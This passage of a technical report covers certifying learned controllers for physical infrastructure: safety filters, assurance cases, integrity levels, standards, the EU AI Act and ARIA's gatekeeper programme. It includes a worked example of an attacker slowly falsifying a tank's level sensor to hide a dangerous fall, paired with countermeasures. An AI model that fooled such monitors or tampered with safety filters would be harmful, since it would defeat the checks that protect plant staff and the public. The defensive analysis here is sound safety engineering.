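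where $k$ is a small allowance for ordinary error. Random errors mostly cancel out, while a persistent one accumulates. With $k = 0.01$ metres and a steady error of 0.02 metres, $C_t$ reaches 0.2 metres after 20 intervals, or five hours. If each error is still within the proof's bounds, the engineers can correct the prediction model and review whether the bounds still leave enough room. An error outside them invalidates the proof, and control should pass to a backup controller whose own proof allows for it.

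Maintenance can suddenly change how equipment performs. Luo and colleagues explain that chillers lose efficiency over months or years as dirt and mineral deposits build up, and that cleaning restores it immediately. It is therefore sensible to return to parallel running for a while after major maintenance.

Sensors can fail in ways that look like normal operation. Luo and colleagues found missing data, frozen readings, sudden jumps and physically impossible values. When readings were briefly missing, their software reused earlier ones. In the tank, a 15-minute-old reading can be 0.3 metres too high, so the 1.6-metre threshold would have to rise to 1.9 metres.

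Comparing sensors that measure the same thing can reveal slow drift. When only one chiller is running, the water leaving it should be the same temperature as the water in the shared supply pipe. At one site, the two sensors differed by 2°F, and the learned controller adapted by setting the chiller to 47°F so that the pipe's sensor read 45°F, the upper limit. This saved energy, but if a technician had recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting would have produced water 2°F above the limit until the controller adapted again. If the pipe's sensor was the faulty one, the water was already too warm.

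An attacker can imitate slow drift. Suppose the attacker falsifies the reading of the tank's level, increasing the error by 0.01 metres with each reading, while the controller holds the reading steady at 1.6 metres. After 60 readings, or 15 hours, the true level is 1 metre. The running total would not reveal this, because the false reading hides the fall. Comparing the reading with the measured inflow and outflow would reveal it, unless the attacker falsified those as well. The surest protection is an independent float switch, wired directly to the pump, that no one can alter over the network. When sensors disagree, the controller no longer has a reliable measurement of the state, so it should hand over to a backup that does not depend on the suspect reading.

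Retraining can change a policy's behaviour even when its average performance improves. Luo and colleagues retrained their networks every day and tested whether they predicted relationships that experts understood, such as how energy use changes when a chiller's temperature setting moves by half a degree. A combined score from many such tests became their main criterion for deploying a new version, because ordinary prediction error had failed to detect networks that ignored the settings. Passing these tests does not show that a policy's actions are safe. Before each release, engineers should also repeat any proof about the network's weights, run the old and new policies on the same recorded states, examine the largest differences, and keep the old version ready.

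Luo and colleagues' controller also explored during operation by favouring actions whose predicted effects were less certain, so that it could learn from the results. It did this on about 5% of its decisions, or 14 a day. Engineers should label these actions in the log, since they can otherwise look like a fault in the policy.

### Several learned controllers on one grid

All these checks, like the safety proof, cover only one controller. The proof assumes that disturbances from everything else stay within stated bounds, but other controllers can push them outside those bounds. Suppose two operators control generators that feed the same line, which has 20 megawatts of spare capacity. Each operator's filter allows an increase of 15 megawatts, which is safe if nothing else changes. If both operators add 15 megawatts at once, they overload the line by 10 megawatts.

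Giving each operator half the spare capacity restores the guarantee, but one may have to stop at 10 megawatts while the other uses none. In general, each proof has to assume a bound on what the other controllers do, and each controller needs a proof that it stays within its bound. Retraining one policy can invalidate a proof about another, unless a filter enforces the bound.

Controllers can also together disrupt a system that none of them monitors, such as the power grid. If the controllers of 500 cooling tanks run the same software and use the same electricity prices, they may all start their pumps in the cheapest quarter of an hour. If each tank's pumps draw 200 kilowatts, demand jumps by 100 megawatts. The water level in every tank stays within its limit, but demand may rise faster than was assumed in a proof about the grid.

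The US research organisation RAND has simulated the spread of AI among grid operators. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, adapted an existing model with two kinds of operator, some who generate power and others who buy it for groups of consumers. Each seeks its own profit, but all lose if supply and demand do not match. They take turns in random order, and each chooses action $a$ with probability

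$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{T u(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{T u(a')}},$$

where $u(a)$ is the operator's payoff. A larger $T$ makes the best action more likely, though poor ones remain possible. Operators with AI choose from all their actions, and those without it only from actions close to their present one.

Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each level of adoption. With one or three AI-enabled operators of each kind, total welfare rose and stayed high. From six of each kind upwards, a growing number of runs fell into a much worse equilibrium and rarely recovered. An operator with a full range of actions occasionally makes a large mistake, and the next operator to act may be unable to compensate. When AI-enabled operators were also limited to small changes, the runs became stable again. The loss in these runs was about a fifth of the loss in the bad equilibrium, but about 60 times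 the loss in the runs with few AI-enabled operators.

The simulation is weak evidence about real grids. It contains no learned policies or safety filters, and it represents AI only as a wider range of partly random choices. Three other advantages of AI (faster decisions, more reliable communication and choosing the best action more often) did not cause the same decline. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the original model's results. In their version, the grid also tended to end up in the bad equilibrium when every operator had a full range of actions and none counted as AI-enabled. The study is a working paper without formal peer review.

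RAND recommends that regulators set up test environments for grid AI and require power companies to report where they use it. Tapia and colleagues also suggest restricting the actions available to AI-enabled operators. Limiting how much each controller can change its output in one step would do this, and a safety filter can enforce the limit. The limit would also provide the bound on other controllers' behaviour that each proof requires, but it would slow the response when the grid needs a large correction.

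## Certifying a learned controller

A regulator or independent assessor usually has to approve a learned controller before it takes over equipment that could hurt people. A mathematical proof is only part of the evidence they need. The operator must also show that the proof's assumptions hold at the particular plant, that the installed equipment matches the system described in the proof, and that someone will notice if either stops being true.

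### An assurance case for the cooling tank

Operators present this reasoning as an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument starts with one claim about the whole system and breaks it into sub-claims that evidence can support directly.

Suppose a learned policy sets the tank's pump speed, and a filter switches the pump to full speed whenever the level reading is below 1.7 metres, a threshold that allows for a sensor error of 0.1 metres. The tank has two level sensors and a spare pump. The main claim is that dangerous failures, which let the level fall below 1 metre, happen at a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, or less than once in about 1,100 years.

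| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the level above 1 metre prevents the harm | Hazard analysis, reviewed by the staff who run the reactor | A hazard that nobody listed, such as an overflow |
| The level never falls by more than 0.3 metres in 15 minutes | Pipe and pump capacities, compared with plant records | A burst pipe, or a new consumer on the circuit |
| The filter's rule keeps the level above 1 metre whatever the policy proposes | Machine-checked proof | A delay that the proof leaves out |
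| The installed filter follows the rule and meets its deadline | Code review, timing tests on the real control computer, calculated hardware failure rates | A threshold entered in the wrong unit |
| Readings are within 0.1 metres of the true level | Calibration records, comparison of the two sensors | A fault that shifts both sensors |
| A pump reaches full speed within 15 minutes of a command and matches the outflow | Monthly tests of both pumps | A power cut that stops both pumps |
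| The policy cannot alter the filter | Separate computers, no write access, inspection of the network | A maintenance connection that someone left open |
| Staff notice when an assumption stops holding | Alarms on the model's errors, tested before the controller enters service | An alarm that staff have learned to ignore |

Only one of the eight sub-claims rests on a mathematical proof, and the others can fail even if the proof is correct. The others must also be as strong as the main claim. If a pipe like this one bursts once in 1,000 years, that is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ bursts per hour, which alone exceeds the rate the claim allows. The operator could exclude bursts from the claim, but would then need a separate emergency water supply with its own assurance case.

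The acceptable failure rate comes from a risk analysis, not from the proof. The main international text on AI in safety equipment is ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024). The identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), describes how an assurance case can link technical evidence to a general criterion for acceptable risk. One such criterion is that the risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. Another, from French railways, is that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. Under that criterion, the tank's operator would also need to know how safe the old hand-tuned rule was.

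Adding a human supervisor does not always strengthen the safety case. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who takes over from an automated car because it seems too cautious, without realising there is black ice on the road. Operators at the rubber plant in Yokkaichi faced a similar decision when the learned controller's valve movements surprised them. They wanted to switch it off, but had no easy way to tell whether the movements were dangerous or just unfamiliar.

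### Why testing alone falls short

Suppose the operator tried to support the whole claim by running the system and waiting for failures. If dangerous failures happen independently at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the operator needs a test so long that a system with exactly that rate would pass it at most 5% of the time:

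$$e^{-\lambda T} \le 0.05, \qquad T \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3.0}{10^{-7}} = 3 \times 10^7 \text{ hours}.$$

One system would have to run for about 3,400 years without a dangerous failure. If it failed once during the test, the required time would rise to about 5,400 years. A single year without a dangerous failure supports an upper limit of one failure every four months, which is 3,400 times too high.

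A thousand identical tanks could collect the hours in 3.4 years, but only if their failures are independent and nobody changes the policy in that time. Failures are not independent when a heat wave affects all the tanks at once, and retraining changes the policy. In simulation, a hundred computers that each simulate 1,000 hours of operation per hour would finish in 300 hours. But they would establish the failure rate of the simulated tank, which excludes any failure, such as a burst pipe, that nobody programmed into the simulator.

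Testing is still necessary, because it can reveal mistakes in the proof's assumptions or in the installed software. Testing alone cannot show that the failure rate is so low, so most of the safety argument has to come from the design.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for electronic equipment that carries out safety functions. A safety function brings equipment into a safe state, or keeps it there, to protect against a particular hazard. The tank's safety function runs the pump at full speed when the level is low. The standard's four safety integrity levels (SILs) set how reliable a safety function must be. The table gives the usual numerical ranges and how long a test would have to run without failure to support the upper limit of each hourly range with 95% confidence.

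| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, frequent or continuous use | Probability of failure when needed, at most one use a year | Failure-free test of one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 34,000 years |

The tank's claim therefore corresponds to SIL 3. Engineers can calculate these rates for random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks, because manufacturers know how often such parts fail. A design mistake, by contrast, produces the same error every time the same situation arises, until someone corrects the design. The standard addresses these systematic failures with rules on how engineers specify, write, review and test software, and the rules become stricter at higher levels.

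A neural network's wrong response is a systematic failure, but most of these rules do not fit neural networks. Engineers can trace each part of ordinary software back to a requirement in its specification, but a network's weights come from training on data or simulated experience, and nobody can say which requirement a particular weight fulfils. TR 5469 notes that some functional safety standards explicitly forbid AI.

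The usual workaround is to apply the integrity requirement to the filter and the backup, not the network. The certifier then assumes that the network may propose any action at any time. For the tank, only the sensors, a rule with one comparison, the pumps and their wiring must meet SIL 3. Engineers have long experience of certifying such equipment.

TR 5469 includes this arrangement among its possible designs, but its classification of AI by role still covers the network. At Usage Level A, the AI is part of the safety-related system. At Level B, engineers use the AI only to develop such a system. At Level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At Level D, separation and control of the AI's behaviour ensure that it has no effect on the safety function. One example of Level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. A learned policy behind a filter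 does this, so it probably belongs at Level C unless the operator can show that the filter would work equally well however often the policy triggered it.

A second scale describes how well engineers can verify the technology. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. According to TR 5469, most deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III, while the software libraries that run them can be Class I. TR 5469 offers a route for Class III technology only at Level D. Separating the policy from the filter can therefore determine whether a controller can be certified.

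### Three objections to relying on the filter

If the policy and the filter read the same sensor, one fault can cause both the dangerous proposal and the failure to stop it. Adding a second sensor helps less if some faults affect both. Suppose each sensor develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and technicians test both once a year. If the faults were independent, both sensors would be faulty together about 9 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. But if 5% of the faults have a common cause, such as a wrong calibration procedure, these alone disable both sensors at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is half of what the tank's claim allows. Using a sensor of a different type, maintained by different people, would reduce this share. The International Electrotechnical Commission says the third edition of IEC 61508 will include requirements on common-cause failures in its part on hardware.

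Frequent interventions also weaken the argument. Engineers often design protection systems for events that happen less than once a year. At one demand a year, a filter that fails on one demand in 1,000 leads to an accident about once in 1,000 years. In the earlier example, the tank's filter intervened twice a day, or 730 times a year. With the same failure probability, it would let a dangerous action through about every 16 months. A filter used this often is part of normal control, so the hourly limits apply to it. An operator can write a maximum intervention rate into the assurance case and return to the old controller when the policy exceeds it.

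The filter can also become as complex as the policy. The tank's filter is a single comparison, but a filter for a large grid may have to solve thousands of power-flow equations in each cycle. The rollout filter of Oh and colleagues contained a simulator and a learned fallback policy. If such a filter has to meet the integrity requirement, the original problem returns, because a neural network that makes safety decisions automatically is at Usage Level A.

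Proving that software is correct also takes a lot of work. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify.

A partial answer is to separate finding a safe action from checking it. A large, untrusted program can search for a plan that ends in a known safe state. A much smaller program then checks the plan and sends the stored backup action if the check fails. Only the small program, the backup and the equipment they depend on need a high integrity level. The check is simpler for a train than for a power grid because a grid cannot simply stop.

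The simplest filter may be the easiest to certify but also the most conservative. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that it imitates the limiter, which removes the reason for using it.

### What the standards cover

TR 5469 provides information but sets no requirements. A technical specification that will set them, TS 22440, is in preparation. One reason given in the proposal, published by the British standards body as BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, is that the existing general safety standards do not comprehensively address AI. Engineers are meant to use TS 22440 together with those standards. According to the German standards body, in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 also covers conventional safety functions that protect a system containing AI, which include most of the filters described here. The comment period on the committee draft of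 Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

IEC 61508 is also changing. Voting on the third edition of Part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), is due to close on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition clarifies how the standard applies to AI but mostly refers readers to other documents for guidance. A BSI draft scope of Part 1 includes Class I software, and Class II software when combined with TS 22440, but not Class III. It also allows engineers to apply integrity levels to the hardware that runs any of the three classes. A BSI draft scope of Part 3, which covers software, mentions Classes II and III together in a garbled sentence, so it is unclear whether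 Class III software will have a route to approval.

EN 50716, the standard for railway software, replaced EN 50128 in 2023. It grades development techniques by integrity level, on the assumption that people write the software to a specification. In aviation, ASTM F3269 describes runtime assurance, which is essentially the Simplex architecture, so the protection does not depend on how engineers made the high-performance controller. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has instead set out how to gain confidence in the learned model itself. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from 2024, covers supervised and unsupervised learning with a model that stays fixed after approval.

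Guidance for nuclear plants and power grids is less specific. In 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US jointly published considerations for AI in nuclear applications. Ofgem, which regulates energy in Great Britain, issued guidance on the ethical use of AI in 2025. Both documents contain principles for managing risk but no procedure for certifying a controller.

| Text | Status | Reinforcement learning | Learning after deployment |
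|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024, for information | Discusses the danger of exploration, with no specific route to approval | Only at Usage Level D |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In preparation | Within the proposed scope, which covers all types of AI unless stated otherwise | No separate rule in the proposed scope |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Final vote | Depends on the software class | No separate rule in the draft scope |
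| EN 50716, railways | Published in 2023 | No specific requirements | No specific requirements |
| ASTM F3269, aircraft | Published | Possible as an untrusted function behind a monitor | Possible in principle on the same condition |
| EASA concept paper, second issue | Published in 2024, guidance | Not covered | Not covered |
| Joint nuclear paper | Published in 2024, principles | No specific procedure | No specific procedure |
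| Ofgem guidance | Published in 2025, good practice | No specific procedure | No specific procedure |

For an operator seeking certification today, the practical route is therefore to avoid certifying the learned policy itself. Learning on the plant itself is the hardest case. TR 5469 warns that a system that explores at random while connected to a dangerous process can be at least as risky as a robot that explores its surroundings. A filter that covers every proposed action removes much of this danger, but the classification would still require the operator to show that exploration has no effect on the safety function.

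### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. For infrastructure, its explanatory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function.

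A neural network that detects overloads and disconnects lines to prevent damage would clearly qualify as a safety component. A policy that is designed only to lower costs and runs behind a conventional filter is harder to classify. The operator can argue that the filter is the safety component and contains no AI, but this argument is much weaker if the assurance case relies on the policy to keep the filter's interventions rare, because a policy failure then makes an accident more likely.

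Railways fall under separate EU legislation rather than this category, and lawmakers are meant to take the Act's requirements into account when they update that legislation. A cooling tank in a chemical plant is not on the infrastructure list either, though the rules on machinery or other products may apply.

The high-risk duties include risk management, technical documentation, logging and human oversight. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Providers of infrastructure systems generally assess their own compliance, so meeting the Act's requirements does not replace an independent safety assessment.

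### Safeguarded AI and SAGEflex

The UK's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, funded by ARIA, is the most ambitious public attempt to make AI certifiable by proof. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI act only if its actions are proven to meet a safety specification. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme invited teams to apply this approach to energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. It also set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning.

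In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part. David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon exist anyway, and that ARIA would probably not have chosen any of the applicants. The programme moved the £18 million to its mathematical toolkit, whose purpose it expanded from controlling physical systems to include verifying software and hardware.

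Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, published a new plan in May 2026. *Safeguarded AI* gives a further reason for the change: early international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The first applications are now in cybersecurity, with a £20 million call for verified software that a separate team of attackers will try to break. This matters for infrastructure too, because an attacker who can rewrite a safety filter defeats every proof about it. But the call covers software security, not the behaviour of a physical plant.

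Work on energy and transport is still planned for later. Ammann describes a possible system with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, in which a certificate would cover their combined behaviour. The tank has the same design. The hope is that AI can write the models and proofs much faster than people can. The programme is due to end in late 2027, which leaves little time for a demonstration on a real grid.

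The project closest to this report's subject is SAGEflex, which coordinates electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries in homes and businesses. *ARIA SAGEflex*, by Oxford's power systems group (PSAL Oxford), says that central control of millions of such devices is infeasible and that multi-agent reinforcement learning could replace it. The group considers the lack of safety guarantees the obstacle to using it in industry. The project aims to build a series of test problems and a software platform, then connect the platform to ARIA's gatekeeper.

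PSAL Oxford lists two results from 2026. One is a learning method for coordinating large numbers of devices within network limits. The other uses reinforcement learning to cap the power of processors in AI data centres, so that the centres can help stabilise grid frequency. PSAL Oxford does not describe either as having a formal safety certificate, so they are evidence of progress in control rather than in certification.

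### How much evidence a plant model needs

Engineers disagree about what evidence can show that a model is conformant. Some say the bounds must come from physics. Others say recorded data can support them, because many plants have no useful physical limit on their disturbances. TR 5469 makes a similar distinction for AI models, which are much easier to reconcile with safety requirements when a known scientific relationship underlies them.

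For demanding claims, the testing calculation is a reason to derive the disturbance bound from physics rather than from records alone. To show from records alone that a disturbance exceeds its bound less than once in 10⁷ hours, an operator would again need about 3,400 years of data. Records can show that a bound is wrong or support weaker claims, but they cannot establish a bound at SIL 3. Runtime monitoring, which Ammann includes among the programme's aims, can also show that a bound is wrong, though sometimes too late.

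### Whether probabilistic guarantees should count

The integrity levels are expressed as probabilities, so a shield's failure probability could perhaps be added to the hardware's failure rates. The adaptive train shield of Feng, Zhu and colleagues had an allowed error probability of one in ten million per episode in most tasks. If an episode were a one-hour journey, this would equal the upper limit of SIL 3 and leave no allowance for brake or sensor failures.

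However, hardware failure rates come from large numbers of similar parts in service, whereas the shield's probability depends on assumptions about sensor noise that nobody can test at such low probabilities. TR 5469 accepts statistical evaluation as part of the justification for Class II and III technology, but notes that it gives no hard upper bound on the error rate and requires test data similar to the data in operation.

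Even a small chance that a guarantee rests on a wrong assumption can greatly raise the expected failure rate. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, but the rate would be 10⁻³ if the underlying assumption were wrong. The expected rate is then about 10⁻⁵ per hour, a hundred times the stated limit. A certifier who accepts a probabilistic guarantee should therefore ask what happens if the assumption is wrong. The guarantee can reasonably count towards the claim if a separate protection system limits the damage, but otherwise it deserves little credit at the higher levels.

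### What retraining should trigger

A strict certifier would require a new assessment after every change to the policy. TR 5469 supports this view, since continuous improvement gradually moves a system away from the behaviour engineers tested. Time in service also becomes weaker evidence after a change, because it was recorded with the earlier version.

Supporters of safety filters reply that the filter and its proof have not changed. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system, but changes that the provider specified and assessed in advance do not count as substantial.

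After retraining, the operator should gather new evidence for every sub-claim in the assurance case that depends on the policy. For the tank, this means checking that the new policy still cannot alter the filter, that it does not trigger the filter more often than the case allows, and that it does not wear out the pumps. The proof and the sensor calibration stay valid. A safety argument that relies on a proof about the network's weights would usually need a new proof as well, so frequent retraining takes much less work with a filter.

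### Who is liable when an assumption fails

Suppose the filter works as specified, but the tank runs dry because the operator has connected a second reactor to the cooling circuit. The supplier can argue that the documents stated the maximum outflow and that the operator exceeded it. The operator can reply that the limit was buried in a proof its staff could not read, and that a competent supplier would have built in an alarm. Either might also blame the certifier for accepting an assumption that nobody was checking.

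New EU rules on product liability treat software as a product and apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can be liable for defects that arise from updates or from continued learning under its control. The rules compensate individuals for injury and damage to private property but don't compensate companies for lost production, so contracts will determine much of the liability between a supplier and an operator.

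A contract can assign each assumption in the assurance case to a named party. For the tank, the operator could be responsible for the maximum outflow and for reporting any new connection, the supplier for the filter's response time, and the installer for the sensors' accuracy. Such a list would omit any assumption that everyone overlooked, so the parties would have to agree in advance who bears that risk or insure against it.
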